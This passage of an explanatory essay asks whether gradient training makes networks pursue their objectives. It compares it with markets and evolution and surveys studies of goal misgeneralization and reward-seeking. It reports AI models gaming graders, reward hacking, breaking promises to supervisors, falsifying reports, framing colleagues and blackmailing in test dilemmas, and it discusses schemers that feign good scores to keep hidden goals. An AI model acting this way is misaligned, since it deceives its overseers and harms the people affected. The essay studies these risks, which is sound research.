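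Steps of realistic size can make the behaviour less stable than the equation suggests. If the self-playing learner uses multiplicative weights, the product of the three probabilities shrinks slightly every round, so its swings widen towards the corners, where it plays almost nothing but one action at a time. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) finds instability even in a two-action game where the replicator equation always converges. Several rules that approach this equation as their steps shrink behave quite differently with larger steps, and some become chaotic.

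Exploration can damp these cycles. Geng and colleagues prove that without it, their learners' paths preserve a kind of volume. A set of starting policies can change shape but never shrink to a point, so the learners can't all settle into a stable equilibrium that mixes the actions. The entropy bonus gradually reduces the influence of old differences between actions, and a large enough bonus lets the learners settle. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where defection damages a shared environment, adding a moderate bonus to the learning rule, without changing the payoffs, even led learners that gave future rewards enough weight to cooperate from any starting point.

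### One learner as a population

In all these results, the population is a single learner's set of action probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit* (2020) equates the frequencies of types in a population with the frequencies of actions in one agent. Actions compete and spread, but they have no aims. When we say that the learner behaves as if it were maximizing reward, we are describing the whole population, not any one of the surviving actions.

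The average behaviour of a crowd of learners isn't enough to predict what the crowd will do next. Imagine 1,000 learners who use Cross's rule and each choose A half the time, and another 1,000 of whom half always choose A and half always choose B. Both crowds choose A 50 per cent of the time. With a step of 0.1, the first crowd's rate rises by a percentage point in the next round, while the second crowd's rate never changes, because each member only ever chooses one action. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, derive an equation that tracks how many learners hold each possible policy. In their simulations it worked well for crowds of about 1,000.

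The match with the replicator equation also requires a separate set of probabilities for each situation, as in a table with one row per situation. Geng and colleagues treat each row as its own population. A neural network has no such rows, because the same weights affect its behavior in many situations.

Suppose a learner meets two situations equally often. In the first, action A gives a reward of 0.8 and action B gives 0.4. In the second, A gives 0.5 and B gives 0.6. A learner with a separate table entry for each situation will learn to choose A in the first and B in the second. If instead a single weight sets the probability of A in both situations, training raises that probability everywhere, because A's reward averages 0.65 and B's averages 0.5. The learner ends up always choosing the worse action in the second situation. No replicator equation for the second situation could produce this,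 since A does worse than average there throughout.

A real network has many weights and can usually tell such situations apart, but how much learning in one situation affects another depends on the network. The proofs linking neural replicator dynamics to multiplicative weights cover policies stored in tables. For networks, Hennes and colleagues relied mainly on experiments. They trained small networks on two simple forms of poker and a bidding game, reversing the rewards partway through. The networks using their rule came close to equilibrium faster than those using the plain gradient.

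## Does gradient training make a network behave as if maximizing its objective?

The mathematical guarantees for a large network are much weaker than those the replicator equation gives for a learner with a separate set of probabilities for each situation.

Training uses a loss $L(\theta)$, a number that measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on the training data. (If the objective is a reward, the loss is minus the average reward.) Gradient descent computes the slope $\nabla L$, which shows how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a little way downhill:

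$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

If the slope never changes by more than $M$ times the distance the weights move, and the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/M$, each step of gradient descent lowers the loss $L$ by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla L\|^2$. The loss has a lower limit, so the slope must eventually shrink to zero. But the slope is also zero at the bottom of a shallow valley next to a deeper one, so training can stop short of the best possible network, as Alchian's grasshopper stopped on a low rock. Engineers also estimate the slope from a small random sample of the data at each step, so some steps raise the loss and the guarantee holds only on average.

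In practice, large networks do very well on their training data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) showed that an image network could learn the labels of 50,000 pictures perfectly even when the labels were random. No network can predict text perfectly, because the writer could always have written something else. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fitted a formula to the losses of over 400 language models. According to the formula, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion words and word pieces typically gives the correct next word or word piece a probability of about 14 per cent. The best possible predictor would give it a probability of about 18 per cent, or about 16 per cent according to a later reanalysis of the same data.

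Training on reward seems to leave a larger gap. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research point out that many language models probably finish training without ever trying cheats that would have raised their reward.

### Three things "maximizes its objective" can mean

Someone who says that a network maximizes its training objective may mean any of these:

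- It scores well in the situations it met in training.
- It would also score well in new situations.
- It acts to raise its score.

The network trained on random labels scored perfectly in training, but on new pictures it was right about one time in ten, no better than guessing among the ten labels.

A text predictor can score well on both old and new text without acting to raise its score. Suppose half the stories in its training data continue at some point with a countdown from a hundred, which is very easy to predict, and the other half with a poem, which is hard. The penalty for each word is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave it. If the network gives each continuation a probability of 50 per cent, its average penalty at that point is 0.69. If it gives the countdown 99 per cent, the average penalty rises to 2.31, because half the time a poem follows. Training therefore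 teaches the network to give each continuation 50 per cent, even though the countdown is easier to predict.

When people later use the network to write stories, it writes a countdown half the time. A network that acted to make its own text easy to predict would write one every time. Training did not push the network to do this, because the training stories already existed and its predictions could not change how they continued.

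Training on reward is different because the network's output determines what happens next and what reward it receives, so the network can score higher by steering what happens. But there is more than one way to steer towards a high score. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, an essay about how training might produce reward-seeking, imagines a health assistant whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The assistant might take over the computer that stores its reward and set the number to infinity. It might instead treat the reward formula as fixed and threaten to kill the user unless they exercise. A more modest assistant might suggest a good exercise routine. All three kinds of assistant could have earned the same reward in training.

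### Why the training data don't settle the goal

Suppose engineers train a tidying robot to decide which objects to pick up. In training, all the rubbish is on the floor and all the toys are on shelves.

| Object | Met in training? | "Pick up rubbish" | "Clear the floor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish on the floor | Yes | Picks up | Picks up |
| Toy on a shelf | Yes | Leaves | Leaves |
| Rubbish on a shelf | No | Picks up | Leaves |
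| Toy on the floor | No | Leaves | Picks up |

The two objectives match on every object the robot has encountered, so more practice on the same objects could not favour either one. The rules "pick up anything that is rubbish or on the floor" and "pick up only rubbish that is on the floor" also fit. With 20 kinds of object missing from training, over a million rules would fit. Winter's responses that no market has tested raise the same problem, and it also occurs in real networks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray.

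Gradient descent still has to end somewhere, and the details of the network decide where. Let $a$ be 1 for rubbish and −1 for a toy, and let $b$ be 1 for the floor and −1 for a shelf. Suppose location stands out more in the camera image, so the network receives it as $3b$. It picks an object up with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = u\,a + v\,(3b),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are its weights. In training $a$ and $b$ are always equal, so the slope for $v$ is always three times the slope for $u$. If both weights start at zero, then by the time the robot is right 99 per cent of the time, $u$ is 0.46 and $v$ is 1.38. For rubbish on a shelf, $z$ is $0.46 - 4.14 = -3.68$, and the robot picks it up only 2.5 per cent of the time. It has learned to clear the floor.

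Suppose earlier training on something else had already given the robot a weight of 3 on rubbish. If it is then trained on the same objects as the first robot until it too is right 99 per cent of the time, it ends with $u = 3.16$ and $v = 0.48$, and it picks up rubbish from shelves 85 per cent of the time. Training it until it is right 99.99 per cent of the time would lower that 85 per cent to 12, so further training can reduce the effect of the starting weight.

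The starting point also matters for real networks, although they have billions of weights and nobody can use a formula like this to work out which solutions they favor. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try early. Training also has to pass through clumsy versions of a strategy before it reaches a skilled one. If a slightly clumsy version earns no reward, training may never reach the skilled one, however well it would score.

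### Does reward become the goal?

The robot in this example follows a rule and doesn't plan. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked what happens if training produces a network that is itself an optimizer. Such a network searches through possible actions or plans and picks the one that does best by an objective represented inside it. The procedural claim is that a trained network works this way. Hubinger and colleagues did not think this was true of every trained network, but they expected it to be more likely when a network has to handle many different tasks, because a single search procedure may be easier to learn than a separate rule for each.

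Training would shape the inner objective only through its effects on the score, so the inner objective could be anything that led to good scores in training. A search procedure aimed at the wrong objective is more worrying than a wrong rule, because it will find new and effective ways to achieve that objective. Hubinger and colleagues also described a case in which high scores are misleading. A network that had a different objective and could detect that it was in training might score well to prevent training from changing that objective.

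In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against the common assumption that a sufficiently capable network trained on reward would make reward itself its objective. Turner counts a network as a reward optimizer if it would choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. In the methods Turner had in mind, which include policy gradients, the network does not receive reward as an input. Instead, the training program uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led up to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the computation that led up to the reward was probably something like "there is rubbish ahead, so grab it", and training strengthens that computation. Training can strengthen a thought such as "this will earn me reward" only if the robot had it.

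Turner also rejected the direct argument from selection. Evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who use contraception. When reward always comes with rubbish going into a bin, training that selects for one selects equally for the other. Certain learners have been proven to end up with the best possible policy, but only under the assumption that they try everything, including things that would destroy them. A robot that already cared about tidying and understood its own training would avoid pressing its reward button, because the resulting changes to its weights might stop it from tidying.

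This shows that selection for reward doesn't guarantee reward-seeking, but not that reward-seeking is unlikely. Two kinds of system make it more plausible. One kind plans ahead by predicting the reward from each sequence of actions and choosing the sequence with the highest prediction. Such a program acts to raise its predicted reward because its designers built it to, though the sequences it compares need not include tampering with the reward.

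The other kind is a network that has learned about reward before reward training begins. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people train language models, so they can reason about what the grader will want from the start of reward training. Turner conceded in a 2025 note that the 2022 argument had missed this, and that training on human feedback may well strengthen such reasoning.

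The comparison with evolution is also weaker in this case. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that people want things besides descendants because our ancestors couldn't tell how each action affected reproduction. A model that can work out how a program will grade its answer has much more of the understanding our ancestors lacked, at least during training.

### Motives that score equally well

Mallen and Shlegeris try to put these positions into one framework. In it, a network contains many patterns of computation that influence its behaviour, and training strengthens the patterns whose effects cause them to be strengthened. They call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to some result. This is an as-if claim, since they say explicitly that they are modelling the network's behaviour and that the network may contain nothing structured like a motive.

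We can predict whether training will favour a motive by working out what a network with that motive would do and what reward that would bring. For example, a network might seek a high number in the log file where the computer records its reward. If it can edit the file without affecting the reward that training uses, the editing will not lead training to strengthen the motive. But if passing tests is the only way to raise the number, the network will pass tests, and training will strengthen the motive.

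Suppose now that a program grades a coding model with ten tests, one of which is faulty and demands a wrong answer. A model that wants only to write correct code passes nine. Three other kinds of model would pass all ten:

- a reward-seeker, because it wants the reward;
- a schemer, which wants something in the distant future and needs to keep its influence until then;
- a model with a patchwork of narrower habits, one of which is to make tests pass.

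So the motive the developers intended scores lowest whenever their grading has flaws, and the other three score the same, though they would act differently after training. The schemer would try to gain power, since power is useful for almost any long-term aim. A reward-seeker might keep doing whatever the people in charge reward, while the patchwork could do almost anything, including behaving much as before. "Reward-seeker" itself covers several motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a network that seeks reward over a whole training episode from one that seeks the return on a single action, and does not single out either as the one that training produces.

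The choice among these motives depends on the same kind of bias that made one robot clear floors and the other pick up rubbish. Mallen and Shlegeris list several such biases. A single general motive may take fewer weights to store than a large collection of habits. There are many more possible long-term aims than ways of seeking reward, which favours schemers if training picks more or less at random. Habits are quicker to carry out, though, and a reward-seeker doesn't have to work out why reward would serve some further aim. Pretraining on human text might favour the intended motive, if the text makes it familiar. These considerations favour different motives and nobody knows how much each one matters, so the framework is better at ruling motives out than at predicting which one training will produce.

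Developers also select models by criteria other than the training objective, since they test a model after training and may discard it or train it again. A model that openly cheats for reward could score highest in training and never be released to the public. Testing selects against reward-seekers that developers can recognize, which gives an advantage to any they can't.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

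Much of the argument so far has been verbal, and researchers have recently begun to put it into equations. We can treat a model's possible outputs as a population, as before. Let $s_i$ be 1 if output $i$ has some trait, such as mentioning the grader, and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's overall frequency is $T = \sum_i p_i s_i$, and if the probabilities follow the replicator equation,

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \sum_i p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)\,s_i = \mathrm{Cov}(s,r) = T(1-T)\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0),$$

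where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards of outputs with and without the trait. This is the covariance term of the Price equation. If a tenth of the outputs mention the grader and earn 0.7 on average while the rest earn 0.6, the trait becomes more common at a rate of 0.9 percentage points per unit of time.

A trait can spread during training without causing higher reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates training in which reward depends on each output's hidden quality, and a trait is only correlated with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the Price equation tracked its frequency very well. When no output had the trait initially, its frequency stayed at zero. For example, a model could come to open more of its answers with "Certainly" if its better answers happened to start that way.

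For one task, then, it matters whether answers that involve thinking about the grader get more reward. When there are many tasks, it also matters how much practice on one helps with the others. Suppose a model gets 1,000 practice attempts in total. A special trick works in only one environment (a type of task with its own grading) and succeeds with probability $k/(k+50)$ after $k$ attempts there. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader rewards, is harder to learn, but attempts in every environment count towards it. It succeeds with probability $k/(k+200)$ after $k$ attempts in total.

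| Environments | Attempts in each | Success of special tricks | Success of general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 4 | 250 | 83% | 83% |
| 20 | 50 | 50% | 83% |
| 100 | 10 | 17% | 83% |

*Physics of RL* models reinforcement learning with an equation much like the replicator equation. In each attempt, the network either reasons about reward or doesn't, and it gets better at whichever approach it uses more. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out because it starts out more successful or because it improves fast enough to catch up. In simulations with many environments, reward-seeking became dominant once there were enough environments, provided that it was more successful on average and transferred between environments at least as well as the specialized strategies did. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed, approximately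 following a power law. For example, if starting out a hundred times rarer means it needs ten times as many environments, starting out ten thousand times rarer means it needs about a hundred times as many.

The essay's author warns against taking the model's details seriously. The model assumes that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help a reward-seeker at all. This is unlikely, since a reward-seeker that knows what the grader rewards must still be able to do the work. One commenter objected that reward-seeking might accompany ordinary skill without contributing to it. If it adds nothing to what the network can already do, and thinking about the grader is a disadvantage, training should remove it.

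Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general theory in December 2026. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces it as "trait selection decomposition", a way to measure how much each pressure in training makes a trait more or less common. They tested it on several training set-ups. The theory predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward. Experiments on whether this happens have had mixed results so far. Højmark and colleagues found growing signs of it in one OpenAI model, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect in an open model.

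Arithmetic is also useful across environments, as another commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out, and so is following instructions. Variety alone is therefore no reason to expect a reward-seeker rather than a model that follows instructions. Reward-seeking can gain an advantage only from tasks where disobeying earns more reward. Suppose flawed grading gives reward-seeking 0.5 more reward on 2 per cent of tasks, and the two behaviours earn the same on the rest. The average advantage is then 0.01, and under the replicator equation reward-seeking takes about 690 units of time to grow from one in a thousand attempts to half of them. If 20 per cent of tasks are flawed, it takes about 69.

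Developers can slow this down by fixing the grading, though Mallen and Shlegeris expect that to get harder as the tasks get harder. Developers can also change the instructions, which is known as inoculation prompting. If they tell the coding model during training to pass the tests by any means, an obedient model also passes all ten, and reward-seeking loses its advantage.

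## What do experiments show trained networks pursue?

An experimenter can find out which of several goals a network has learned by putting it in a situation where those goals call for different actions. For the tidying robot, a toy on the floor would be enough. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this with a video game called CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

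### A coin that moved

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only way to score. Langosco and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay against the wall at the right end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The network still dodged the enemies well, but it generally ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level.

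How often a player gets the coin is poor evidence of whether it is pursuing the coin, since a player often runs into it on the way past. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained network got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained network was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

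In training, running right, reaching the wall and getting the coin all earned the same reward. To separate running right from reaching the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the network reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. It therefore moved as if it were maximizing distance to the right, even though its critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates.

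Another of their games rewards the player only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers tested the network with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. This resembles evolutionary mismatch, such as the human craving for sugar.

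Moving the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is surprising because a network that ignored the coin would still have picked it up by accident in about half of those levels, so it would have lost only about 1 per cent of its reward. But training lasted 200 million time steps, so even that small difference had many chances to affect the network. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the network to find them anywhere.

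Varying the training had a more gradual effect in a maze game where the player looks for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the network headed for that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position within a small region around the corner during training helped, but the network kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

All these networks were small and played simple games. The experiments support as-if descriptions of what the networks did, such as "it collects keys", but not the procedural claim. Langosco and colleagues note that a network can pursue the wrong goal without searching through plans, and that they did not test whether theirs searched.

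### Scoring the claim that it maximizes something

How well does "it maximizes $U$" have to fit before it tells us anything? MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number. They imagine a maximizer of $U$ that sometimes slips, and takes each action $a$ with a probability $p_\beta(a)$ proportional to $e^{\beta U(a)}$. If $\beta$ is zero the imagined maximizer acts at random, and if $\beta$ is very large it almost never slips. The researchers choose the $\beta$ that best predicts what the real system did, then subtract what random guessing among the $n$ possible actions would have achieved. For a single decision, the score is

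$$\max_\beta\, E\big[\ln p_\beta(a)\big] - \ln\frac{1}{n}.$$

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting maximizer also succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so the score is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + \ln 2 = 0.19$. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

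We can apply the score to a simplified version of the coin game. Suppose a network at a fork goes right 95 per cent of the time, wherever the coin is.

| Where the coin is | Score for "gets the coin" | Score for "goes right" |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Left or right equally often | 0 | 0.49 |

Both descriptions fit the system's behavior in the training situation, but only one fits its behavior in the new situation. The score therefore depends on the set of situations as well as the system, as MacDermott and colleagues point out. They add that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different surroundings.

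A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also gets 0.19, because "it minimizes cheese" predicts its behaviour just as well. Giving worse-than-random performance a minus sign would fix this. The choice of $U$ matters even more. If $U$ can depend directly on a system's own actions, anything that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score, because $U$ can reward exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative.

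Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or a full stomach, and argue that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the animal. This seems right, but an as-if claim is only a claim about fit. An experimenter can also separate some of these goals by offering the mouse bread instead. The objection does establish that a high score for one goal can't rule out a similar goal that nobody tested.

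Their other objection, that the method treats everything outside the system as chance, is harder to answer. Two mice after the same cheese, for example, respond to each other. Accounting for this makes the amount of computation grow very quickly with the number of possible decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues tried their score only in a small grid world. For language models, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how much of its ability a model uses when somebody gives it a goal:

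$$\frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of acting at random}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{result of acting at random}}.$$

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler. Each model first measured blocks as its only job, to show how accurately it could do so. If random choices would give a tower of 15 centimetres, measuring that accurately would give 18, and the model's tower reaches 17, the model scores two thirds because it gained two of the three possible extra centimetres.

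Most of the eight models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements, and encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The test also doesn't show whether a model has any goal of its own, because it measures how hard the model works at an assigned one.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

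*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for reward-seeking in language models by changing their beliefs about the grader. A reward-seeker should change its behaviour in response.

Telling a model what the grader rewards doesn't work well, because the model may detect that it is being tested. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer. They therefore wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and papers about what the grader rewards, and trained the model further on them. The documents described preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, because the model might have copied the behavior.

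A model that learns that graders like single quotation marks in code may also conclude that users like them. To rule this out, the researchers trained one copy of each model on a story in which the grader prefers single quotation marks and the company's leadership prefers double ones, and a second copy on a story with the preferences reversed. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses single quotation marks than the second. If the first uses them 70 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points. An indifferent model would have a gap of about zero.

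Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests and three matters of style, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a made-up European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little. The rise was clear in two of the four main tests, but the results were mixed in the other two.

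The next experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
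| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that its developers wanted the task done, so it had not simply become less honest. Across the two conditions, it did what the grader rewarded about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the early checkpoint. If we treat keeping and breaking the promise as the mouse's two directions, "it does what the grader rewards" scores 0.01 for the early checkpoint and 0.35 for the late one. "It keeps its promises" describes the early checkpoint slightly better, with a score of 0.07, but is useless for describing the late one. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

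Two checks give good reason to think that the method measures something real. In the first, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. When the models chose between two equivalent ways of building a list, the cheating training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. In the second, Højmark and colleagues trained three models themselves, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified the right party, although in three of the four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

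However, the rise over training comes from a single run of one model, and vigji's test of an open model didn't find the same effect. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises. Training on the documents also creates a new model, which might differ from the original in ways nobody checked. Because the run left out safety training, the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

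The design also can't show why a model sides with the grader, since both a schemer and a reward-seeker would do so. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need a situation in which the grader's approval no longer helped the schemer.

Still, the results support somewhat more than an as-if claim. A model's behaviour can change with its beliefs about the grader only if it has some representation of what the grader rewards. The model sometimes describes this in its written reasoning, but that reasoning is an incomplete guide. In tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent.

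Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that altering the internal activity of its model Claude Fable 5 to weaken its representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training. This is evidence that the model uses the representation. None of these experiments tested whether the model also compares its options by how much reward each would bring, as the full procedural claim requires.

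### Does learned cheating spread?

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might have picked up a few tricks, a general interest in reward, or something like a dishonest character. Each should lead to different behavior outside coding. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat in the company's own training environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

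Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore ran a similar experiment on four open models at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They built programming tasks with three loopholes. They told the models about the loopholes either in the prompt, along with a request not to use them, or through synthetic documents like those in the o3 study.

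All four models learned to cheat in most training settings when the prompt described the loopholes, despite the request, and two did with documents alone. But the cheating models did not consistently misbehave elsewhere. These are the results for the models that learned from documents, where "seed" means a repeat of the same training with different random numbers.

| Model | Average misbehaviour over six tests | Framing a colleague |
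|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

One test accounts for most of the misbehaviour, and without it the first model's average would be about 2 per cent. Some of the misbehaviour may not come from cheating, since one control model, which had the same training without the loopholes, also came to misbehave slightly more. In two of the four models, the documents alone raised the average before any training on reward.

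None of the three explanations fits these results well. Framing a colleague earned no reward in training, so learning a few coding tricks wouldn't lead to it, and an interest in reward would lead to it only if the model thought somebody was rewarding it. A generally dishonest character would explain it, but should have appeared more evenly across the other tests. The training may also have made the models worse in ways that most of the tests missed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that had learned to exploit its reward and scored 0 per cent on the main test of misalignment, but showed more of the internal activity that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" than an ordinary version did.

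### Training on the test

Developers who find a model misbehaving in a test can train it on similar cases until it stops. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4 (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Their tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then trained it on various sets of examples. Sizes in the table are in tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads.

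| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with good ethical reasons for its choice | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples look much less like the tests, because a person faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. Yet training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on near-copies of the tests. It also worked better on a separate automated audit of a wider range of behaviour, where training on the near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved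 much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training.

The rules "don't blackmail people in stories like this one" and "don't harm people to get your way" lead to the same choices in the dilemmas, so a low score in the tests can't show which rule the model has learned. The audit comes closer to doing so, although a model that detected the audit and acted to pass it would also do well.

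The wording of the reasons mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. In one of the tests, the model also behaved worse when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that it then fell back on what it had read about AIs in fiction. In support of this, training on many documents about the constitution, along with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though few of the stories resembled the tests.

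These experiments used mostly small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating. But the results suggest that what a model learns from an example depends partly on the text it was trained on earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on different documents about how the models should behave, then gave them identical examples of good behaviour. The models learned different values, just as the two tidying robots learned different rules from the same objects.

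## Where does the analogy between markets, evolution and training break down?

Before there were trained networks to test, people had to infer what such networks would pursue from other kinds of selection, and many people still cite human evolution as a warning. Markets, evolution and training all meet the basic conditions for selection, but they differ considerably in the details.

| | Markets | Natural selection | Gradient training |
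|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Firms' routines | Genes | One network's weights, from step to step |
| What carries success forward | Lasting habits, reinvested profit, imitation | Copies of genes | The adjusted weights |
| Who sets the criterion | Nobody, though laws affect it | Nobody | The designers |
| Is there a population? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Information about which way to improve | Managers' guesses | None | The slope of the loss for every weight |
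| Does the criterion shift as the survivors change? | Yes, through prices | Often, through rivals, prey and mates | Not on fixed text, but it can in games against other learners |
| When does it stop? | When no firm finds a profitable change | When no available mutation can spread | When the slope is zero or the designers stop it |

### One network instead of many

In Alchian's account, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, and one that does can go years without improving. A network in training has no competitors, and gradient descent keeps changing it as long as the gradient isn't zero, however well it already performs.

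Having no population is also a disadvantage in training. Some of Alchian's travellers found the road with petrol because there were enough of them to try every road, whereas if a single network gets stuck in a poor local minimum, there is no other network to overtake it. Developers could train many networks and keep the best, but Quintin Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that a fixed amount of computing produces more ability when used on one big model than on millions of tiny ones.

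At other levels, one learner's possible actions can behave like a population, as the replicator results showed, and so can the models that companies sell. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* discusses Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection among AI systems will give them the drives for self-preservation and dominance that evolved creatures have. Whether a process counts as natural selection is partly a matter of degree. Another essay with the same title gives computer viruses as a marginal case, because the most infectious ones survive but many never mutate. AI models seem marginal too as long as companies decide what goes into the next one. They would be a much clearer case if they could copy themselves without anyone's permission.

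### What the gradient adds

A bakery's accounts show that it lost money but not which of its routines to change. The owner can make an informed guess, whereas mutations are random. In training, the gradient is like a report that lists every decision the bakery makes and how much profit would change if it did slightly more or less of each. An owner might realize that adding a night shift and a van together would be profitable, but the report wouldn't show this because it covers only slight changes.

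Is training then a different kind of process from blind selection, or just a faster one? For the simplest kind of selection, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, show that it is just faster. They take a single network, add a small random number to every weight, and keep the change only if the loss doesn't rise. If the random numbers have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average change per attempt is

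$$E[\Delta\theta] = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|},$$

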